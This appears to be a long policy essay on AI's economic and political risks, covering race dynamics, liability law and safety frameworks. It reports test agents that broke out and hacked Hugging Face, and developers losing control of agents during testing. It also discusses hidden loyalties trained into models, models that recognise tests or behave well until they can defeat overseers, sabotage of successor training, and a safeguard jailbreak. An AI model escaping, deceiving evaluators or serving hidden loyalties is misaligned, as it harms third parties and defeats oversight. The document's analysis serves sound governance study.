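*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the US economy up to 2030. The model assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. Tasks also depend on one another, so cheaper legal advice can't replace the work of wiring a building. Under the paper's assumptions, if a task's cost falls to a quarter of its former level relative to other prices, its share of spending halves. Spending therefore shifts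 toward work that AI can't do, and electricians' pay rises while office workers' pay lags. Office workers can't quickly become electricians, so some of them stay unemployed.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes three scenarios. In the mildest, AI makes GDP 1.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would otherwise have been and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP is 32 percent higher. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, while other workers earn 34 percent more. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and overall unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent.

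On these figures, workers as a group would gain nothing from the extra growth. For every $100 the economy would have produced without AI, workers would have received $60. With AI, it would produce $132, and workers would receive 45 percent of that, or about $59. The owners' income would rise from $40 to about $73.

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and they leave out advances in robotics and the recession that might follow if laid-off workers spent less. In the model's long run, investors build enough new machines to bring profits back to normal, and wages rise. But that result depends on there being some work in which machines can't replace people, and superintelligence would leave much less such work.

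The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct measure of what AI can do for a paying client. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026, with better tools than the earlier agents had. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision for the version released in November,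 so the best score is probably higher now.

A model's score does not measure the share of remote jobs it could take over. The index excludes projects that require dealing with people, which is a large part of most jobs, though it also excludes some work that suits AI well, such as back-end programming. Whether AI replaces workers also depends on cost, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, not far below the median human price. People also still have to check the work, since an automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted only 6.3 percent.

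National employment figures show little of this so far. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory found that it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

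Freelance markets adjust faster and have already changed. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA that followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7 percent in the most exposed categories. Education, work history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while hourly rates became more useful. AI may therefore weaken skilled workers' bargaining power well before it eliminates their jobs.

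Other freelancers have gained. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for creative work with generative AI grew 90 percent in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13 percent. In professional services where experts work with AI, volume grew 72 percent and earnings rose 22 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, also found larger budgets for AI-related projects. Both companies profit when clients commission AI-related work, but the split between routine and expert work is consistent with Siddiq and Zhang's results.

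Labour's share of US income has fallen to a record low. Wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* reports that a separate official measure, which defines the share differently, was 52.9 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

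AI is only one possible cause of the fall in labor's share of US output. The share was about 58 percent in 1970 and has fallen since, as unions weakened and manufacturing moved abroad. The AI boom can also lower it without replacing any workers, by raising technology companies' profits. Weak hiring could have causes other than AI too. UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* notes that employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, but also that the number of foreign-born workers has dropped by more than a million since January 2025.

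National statistics don't show that AI is already displacing workers on a large scale, but that doesn't mean it won't. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the economy of 2026 would look much the same in each.

The American public seems to expect AI to have moderate economic effects. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI will be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people will use it and how much it will raise productivity. They also asked whether AI will replace workers or assist them, and how long a displaced worker will take to find a new job. Respondents didn't forecast GDP or employment themselves, but when the researchers put the median answers into their model, GDP in 2030 was about 8 percent higher than without AI and cognitive employment about 4 percent lower. These questions don't cover which rules people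 would support, so the survey provides little evidence about public demand for regulation.

### How a small group could take power

Anyone who wants to seize a government today needs thousands of people to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders and officials must keep ministries running, and any of them can refuse, resign or warn the press. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check, because if AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever commands it no longer needs their cooperation. Davidson discusses the argument at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

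A head of state could do this openly, by replacing staff with AI systems that obey only one person. It could also happen in secret. An insider at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and the loyalty would remain when the army or the civil service adopted the model. Or a company's leaders could keep their strongest model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might stop them.

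Alignment doesn't prevent someone from using AI to seize power, because a reliably obedient system is more useful to a usurper than an unreliable one. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, the danger is greater, because the usurper will have removed most of the people who could have corrected it.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, and today's AI can't physically hold a parliament building. Unlike the argument about office jobs, the military version therefore depends on robots and autonomous weapons. But employees could lose their power to check a company much sooner. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he returned within days. A company whose AI did most of its research could ignore a threat like that.

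### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions would stop working without people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which has given even autocratic governments a reason to pay for schools.

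Suppose competition pushes companies to replace most of their workers with AI. The state then gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, so it has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Companies can use some of their profits to lobby against rules that would protect human workers. AI also produces more of the news and entertainment that shape what people want from politics. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities.

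Present data can't test this argument well. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use to illustrate it, wages rise for a time and then collapse, so both rising and falling wages fit the argument. States that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. Many are autocracies that need little from their citizens, but Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps institutions can survive the change if people secure their rights before the new wealth arrives.

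*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could instead bring down a government, or cause a financial crisis that stops investment in AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, because the companies that gain from automation would also gain influence over policy and public opinion. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

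*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from displaced workers to people who can't meet basic needs, and concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen as society adopts AI. Safety tests before release would not reveal this risk to regulators, because a model can displace workers simply by doing its job well.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

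A model that obeys every user will also obey criminals. A serious cyberattack normally requires someone skilled enough to find a flaw, write code that exploits it and move through the victim's network. An AI that can do all of this lets an untrained person carry out such an attack and an expert run many at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no instructions to do so, but a person could direct similar agents at a chosen target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, which means the test can no longer measure improvement.

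To carry out a biological attack, somebody has to obtain a dangerous organism, grow it and spread it, which a language model cannot do. But AI could give a small group without a trained biologist the expert knowledge and help with failed experiments that it lacks. Evidence of this ability is hard to interpret. Claude Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. That skill is useful in medicine, and the result doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon.

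Anthropic tries to separate good uses from bad by offering one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had at first judged Mythos too dangerous to release. It opened the first Fable model to the public in June 2026. Three days later, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it over a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Later versions are on public sale.

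Such safeguards don't work on a model that anyone can download, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. Capable models also help defenders. A software company can use them to find and fix flaws in its code before attackers exploit them, but biological vulnerabilities can't be fixed as quickly.

### Whether societies will adapt

Many economists expect new work to replace the old, as it did after farms and factories mechanised. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 US occupations, gives several reasons a job can survive even if AI does many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, or an institution may need someone to hold accountable. Lower prices may also raise demand enough that the industry hires more people.

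Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that required broader understanding. If AI has that understanding too, it can also do the new jobs. Economists can reply that people would still find work even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power is scarce and more valuable in other uses. But that work might not pay enough to live on. History is a poor guide to the effects of superintelligence, though it is a reasonable one for AI that still needs people for important parts of a job.

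Governments could share the gains instead. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) explains that growth as fast as in the extreme scenario could bring in a lot of tax revenue to support displaced workers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanded unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10 percent. For unprecedented job losses, it suggests new taxes and perhaps a basic income or public investment funds. These measures could prevent poverty, but they don't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, because people who live on a basic income can't strike and the government they rely on would no longer depend on them.

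Competition is the usual answer to concentrated power. If five companies sell similar models, none of them can easily overcharge customers or cut off a rival, and freely downloadable models give smaller firms and countries an alternative. This makes a monopoly less of a concern, but it is less reassuring about a coup, which requires control of one country's army and ministries, whatever the state of the AI market. Competition also pushes companies to automate faster, and a market with many competing companies can still employ very few people.

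### Safety against dispersed power

Suppose a government allows only three companies to train the most capable models and places inspectors in each. The inspectors know where to look, no small company can cut corners to catch up, and nobody can legally publish a dangerous model for download. The risks of accidents and misuse would probably fall.

But a president who wanted a personally loyal AI would then have to pressure only three chief executives. Researchers outside those companies would have no comparable model to use in looking for hidden loyalties. The three companies might also come to influence the regulator that protects them from competition. The withdrawal of Fable in June shows how much control a government can already have over AI. The withdrawal may have been a sensible precaution, but a government could use the same power to deny AI to its opponents.

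Careful rules can reduce this conflict. A law could limit which companies train the most capable models while requiring those companies to sell access widely. Courts and legislators could share supervision with the executive. The army could buy from several suppliers, so that one compromised model would not control everything. Outside auditors could check that models refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. But wide access gives attackers more opportunities, so some abilities would have to be limited to vetted users, and whoever did the vetting would hold a good deal of power.

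The rules in the table address the cause of each harm, including misalignment.

| Harm | Rules that could reduce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Independent testing, monitoring of agents, limits on capability | Tests can miss faults that a model shows only when nobody is checking |
| Loss of paid work and labour income | Unemployment insurance, incentives to automate gradually, taxes on capital, shared ownership | People may come to depend on payments they have little power to defend |
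| Concentration of power | Audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers for governments, wide access, shared supervision | Wide access also helps attackers |
| Gradual disempowerment | Human authority over major public decisions, limits on corporate political influence, stronger democratic institutions | A country or company that keeps people in charge may lose ground to one that doesn't |
| Misuse | Vetted access to dangerous abilities, protection against theft of models, screening of orders for genetic material, faster software repair | Safeguards fail once a capable model is free to download |

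## Why competing companies take too much risk, and what liability can correct

Many people who build frontier AI say they fear a disaster but keep building it as fast as they can. Current and former OpenAI employees have warned of a "meaningful risk" that faster progress will soon lead to an irreversible loss of control, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. These people need not be hypocrites, because a company acts on its own gains and losses, which in a race to build powerful AI differ greatly from everyone else's.

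### Who bears the loss

A developer that causes a disaster can lose no more than it owns, and other people bear the rest of the harm. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, although it had no part in the test and nothing to gain from it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that can ignore such a cost will spend too little on preventing it.

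Caution also helps a company's rivals, because if a developer spends three extra months on testing, a competitor may release first and take the customers. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan cites several other lawsuits with similar allegations.

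Customers might punish a reckless company if they could recognise one. But two models that answer questions equally well can differ greatly in how likely they are to break out of a test, and the company holds most of the evidence about that. Even the state of California, which has subpoena power, says that OpenAI refused to give it details of all the incidents the company knew about.

### A model of the race

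*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

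A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival winning, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for no benefit, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Adding teams raises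 the risk because each team is less likely to have won anyway, and so has less to lose by lowering its safety.

They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, so capability can vary by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
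|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Competing teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is behind takes more risk to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. This complicates governance, because the published test results that help outsiders judge a model also let each developer see how close its rivals are.

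Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With five ignorant teams, halving enmity (*e*) cuts it from 60 to 20 percent. Having fewer teams usually lowers it too, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak, so extra teams make the race safer. At μ = 10, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

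These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with a single winner, while real developers release several models a year, share the market and can learn from accidents. It also treats all safety work as a delay, although some of it improves the product. The direction of the effects still carries over to the real world, especially where developers are closely matched and badly want to beat one another. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, described competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious" (Casper, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*).

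### An invented example with two firms

The effect of liability is easier to see in a smaller example with invented numbers. Two firms are racing, and each chooses to be careful or fast. The winner's AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster if the firm was careful and a 10 percent chance if it was fast. Firms that choose the same speed are equally likely to win, but a fast firm beats a careful one 90 percent of the time. The winner gets 100 if no disaster follows and nothing otherwise.

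Two careful firms can each expect 0.5 × 0.99 × 100, or 49.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| A firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| Firm is fast | 81 | 45 |

Each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and get 45 each, when they could have had 49.5 each by being careful. Each firm loses only 4.5 this way, but if a disaster costs other people 10,000, the expected loss to those people rises from 100 to 1,000.

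Now suppose the winner has to pay an amount D after a disaster. Against a careful rival, a careful firm expects to pay 0.005D and a fast one 0.09D. Care is the better choice when 49.5 − 0.005D is greater than 81 − 0.09D, or when D is above about 371. Against a fast rival, care is better only when D is above about 716.

If D is between those two figures, each firm will be careful only if it expects the other to be. Liability of that size can make a promise of mutual caution worth keeping, but each firm still needs some way to trust that the other will keep it.

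For liability to work, the firm must also be able to pay. If it is worth 300, it can't lose more than 300, whatever a court awards. Against a careful rival, it then expects 54 from going fast and 48 from being careful, so it goes fast, and raising D would not change that.

### Strict liability or negligence

In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For some activities, courts apply strict liability instead, and the defendant pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He thinks frontier AI belongs in the same category because it is unusual and can cause great harm even when its developers are careful.

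Weil's main argument for strict liability is that nobody knows how to prevent some kinds of misalignment. If a model causes harm that no available precaution would have stopped, a court may find that the developer did nothing wrong. The developer then has no financial reason to ask whether it should have built the model. In the invented example, only strict liability makes a careful firm pay for its remaining 1 percent risk.

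Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disagrees, arguing that a court can already find it negligent to release a model that carries a large risk nobody can predict or control. He also argues that strict liability gives worse incentives than negligence when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. The safer way carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable way carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the company, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to pick the safer one, because it might owe nothing if it can show it took reasonable care.

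That is right in principle, but the advantage can be small. If the invented firms paid only when they had been fast, being careful would be the better response to a careful rival when D is above 350, compared with 371 under strict liability. A firm worth 360 would therefore be careful under negligence but fast under strict liability, while a firm worth 300 would be fast under both. Negligence also works only if a court can tell afterwards which firm was careful, and that is difficult when experts disagree about what careful AI development involves.

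The two professors disagree less about misaligned agents than this suggests. When a model does something that would clearly be a crime or serious wrong if a person did it, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the behaviour itself. A victim would not need to identify the faulty decision inside the company, but the developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care.

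Some advocates want legislatures to set the liability rules. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. It would let both victims and attorneys general sue, and it would void contracts that make someone else cover the developer's losses.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is the usual remedy when people can do more damage than they can pay for, so most countries require drivers to carry it. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

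Suppose that each of the invented firms must carry 800 of insurance cover. If a firm's rival is careful, an insurer would expect to pay out 72 for the firm if it is fast and 4 if it is careful. If premiums reflect that difference, even a firm worth 300 does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. But if the insurer can't tell fast firms from careful ones and charges both the same, going fast is again the better choice.

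Compulsory insurance would therefore work mainly by giving insurers a reason to inspect developers and a way to base premiums on what they find. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate those premiums, and none could pay for the worst ones. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) also responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who objects that differing state liability rules would burden small developers most. Compulsory insurance could add to that burden. Losing a few competitors might make the race safer, according to the race model, but it would also concentrate power in the companies that remain.

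### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil points out in Noema magazine that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. If the disaster kills everyone, no court will be left to award damages. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes making companies pay some of the damages earlier. When an AI causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, and the same fault could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the risk of that catastrophe.

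In the invented example, suppose a near miss is six times as likely as a disaster. The winner then has a near miss 60 percent of the time if it was fast and 6 percent of the time if it was careful. A penalty of 120 for each near miss is enough to make care the better choice whatever the rival does, and a firm worth 300 can pay it.

The proposal depends on a close link between the near miss and the disaster. Companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the large danger, and the public would then lose its warnings. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but replies that the formula should give most weight to how much preventing a particular harm also reduces the catastrophic risk. A developer would then owe little for an accident that reveals nothing about the larger danger.

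Weil also concedes that his scheme can deter only catastrophes that come with smaller, more likely incidents. A model that cheats clumsily on hundreds of tasks would cost its developer money long before it did anything terrible. But liability has little effect on the kind of misalignment Bostrom feared most, in which a model behaves well until it can defeat its overseers, because its developer would owe nothing until it was too late.

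Courts would also struggle to set damages. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, so ordinary compensation would be modest. Punitive damages would depend on how likely a similar failure is to end in catastrophe, and experts' estimates of that differ by a very large factor. Weil says current US law greatly restricts punitive damages, so his plan would probably need new legislation.

### What liability might discourage

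A developer earns only part of the value its model creates. When a security researcher uses a model to find a flaw in hospital software, most of the benefit goes to the hospital and its patients. If the developer also had to pay whenever a criminal used the same ability, it might refuse both the researcher and the criminal. Weil suggests subsidising AI work that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still lose money on the researcher's request. This objection is much stronger for misuse than for misalignment, since hardly anyone benefits when an agent breaks out of a test.

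Liability may also discourage companies from looking for danger, because a researcher who discovers that a model deceives its testers has created evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to find the problems in their own models. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate, and that government or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance. In 2024 he and two colleagues described tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, as a way to fill gaps until such regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be the main way to govern AI, because it makes developers pay for the harm they cause others.

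Recent lawsuits support Ramakrishnan's concern. OpenAI published long reports on the Hugging Face attack, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how state attorneys general now cite the company's admissions against it. Another developer might conclude that it should publish less. A duty to report incidents, with a penalty for hiding them, would weaken that incentive.

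### How states and the FTC are using existing law

State attorneys general are acting without waiting for new liability laws. In August 2026, Iowa and 14 other states asked OpenAI to stop the kind of tests that led to the Hugging Face attack until it could show it had them under control, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). But most of the lawsuits so far mainly concern chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging negligence, defective products and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Eight more states sued on October 14, chiefly alleging that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harming children and other vulnerable users.

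Misaligned agents are a smaller part of the October suits. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Arkansas wants a court to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* describes the demand as a bar on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to show that, so granting the demand would in effect ban such models.

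In its suit, filed on November 16, California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community. It argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments, which is also the economists' point about externalities. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

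The fines may matter less than the other remedies. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change it, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations, but an order to halt or redesign testing would probably cost OpenAI far more than the fines. Oregon, which sued the next day over harm to children, wants at least $2.035 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). A sum that large is plausible, since Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media, as Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant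 OpenAI* notes.

The federal inquiry is at an earlier stage. The FTC can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that its investigation became public on September 30, a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two weeks later, the agency demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

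Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC had taken no formal action against either company by early November, and that the inquiry also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. If outside investigators expect to be subpoenaed, some may be less willing to do that work.

Ferguson says the logs show that the agents were following instructions, not acting on their own. He has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct to run security tests hack somebody else, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. His account doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI had told its agents to solve test problems and had not meant them to reach the open internet. But the case for liability doesn't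 depend on his account. California argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack whether or not the agents followed instructions, because it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

Consumer protection law addresses only part of the problem. It prohibits claims that don't match a company's conduct, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, without changing its conduct. Public nuisance law addresses the conduct itself, but California still has to persuade a court that this law covers AI testing.

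### Whether good practice spreads by itself

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also make companies safer, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks these effects are strong enough to counteract it.

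The invented example gives a rough idea of how strong they would have to be. Without liability, a careful firm would need extra benefits worth 31.5 against a careful rival, or 35.1 against a fast one. Its reputation with staff and customers would have to be worth about a third of the prize. Reputation seems unlikely to make up for a practice that loses a company the lead, but it could quite possibly make up for one that takes a few weeks or costs a few million dollars. The argument therefore works best for precautions that are visible and take little time or money. For less visible precautions, employees matter more than customers because they can see inside the company and have skills it needs.

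Amodei's evidence is largely his own experience at a company that benefits from his account, and he doesn't count how many practices spread and how many didn't. In one recent case that supports him, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. But the government was involved, so it is hard to give competition for staff and customers all the credit.

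Customers don't seem to have rewarded caution much. A poll reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* found that 64 percent of American adults think AI is developing too fast. Yet ChatGPT has nearly half of the US chatbot market, according to the states suing OpenAI. Its users may like the product, know little about the incidents or doubt that its rivals are any safer. Anyone who switches to a safer chatbot also bears all the inconvenience but gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

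Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company speeds up the field by leading it. In the race model, a strong competitor close behind gives the leader a reason to cut back on safety, however good the competitor's intentions are. Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside audits and limit the pace of development, so he evidently does not expect the Race to the Top to be enough.

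## Safety frameworks, disclosure laws and voluntary pledges

A court can make a developer pay only after someone has been harmed, but company rules and disclosure laws can apply earlier, while a model is still in training or awaiting release. Most of these rules and laws are based on safety frameworks, in which developers publicly state which capabilities or behaviours trigger which safeguards. Anthropic issued its first framework in 2023. Such frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

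### How a framework works

To write a safety framework, a developer names a dangerous capability or behaviour, chooses a test for it, decides which safeguards a model needs if it reaches a set threshold, and decides who may stop a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this approach to biological weapons. The dangerous capability is significantly helping someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's evaluators measure how much help a model gives. The safeguards include filters on the model's answers, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and protection against theft of the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, judge whether these measures are adequate.

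Misalignment is harder to fit into this scheme. A tester can ask a model for weapons instructions and have an expert grade them, but a model that would sabotage its developer may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It relies instead on a written argument that draws on many kinds of evidence, and it admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

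### Three companies on misalignment

Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that can act alone and conceal their actions well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. The company expects such systems to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence about its own safety, so it reports on some models it has not released. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk of this kind than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

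Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It bases the last claim on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken much of that evidence at once.

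The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against them. The reviewer also found little about how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for loss of control.

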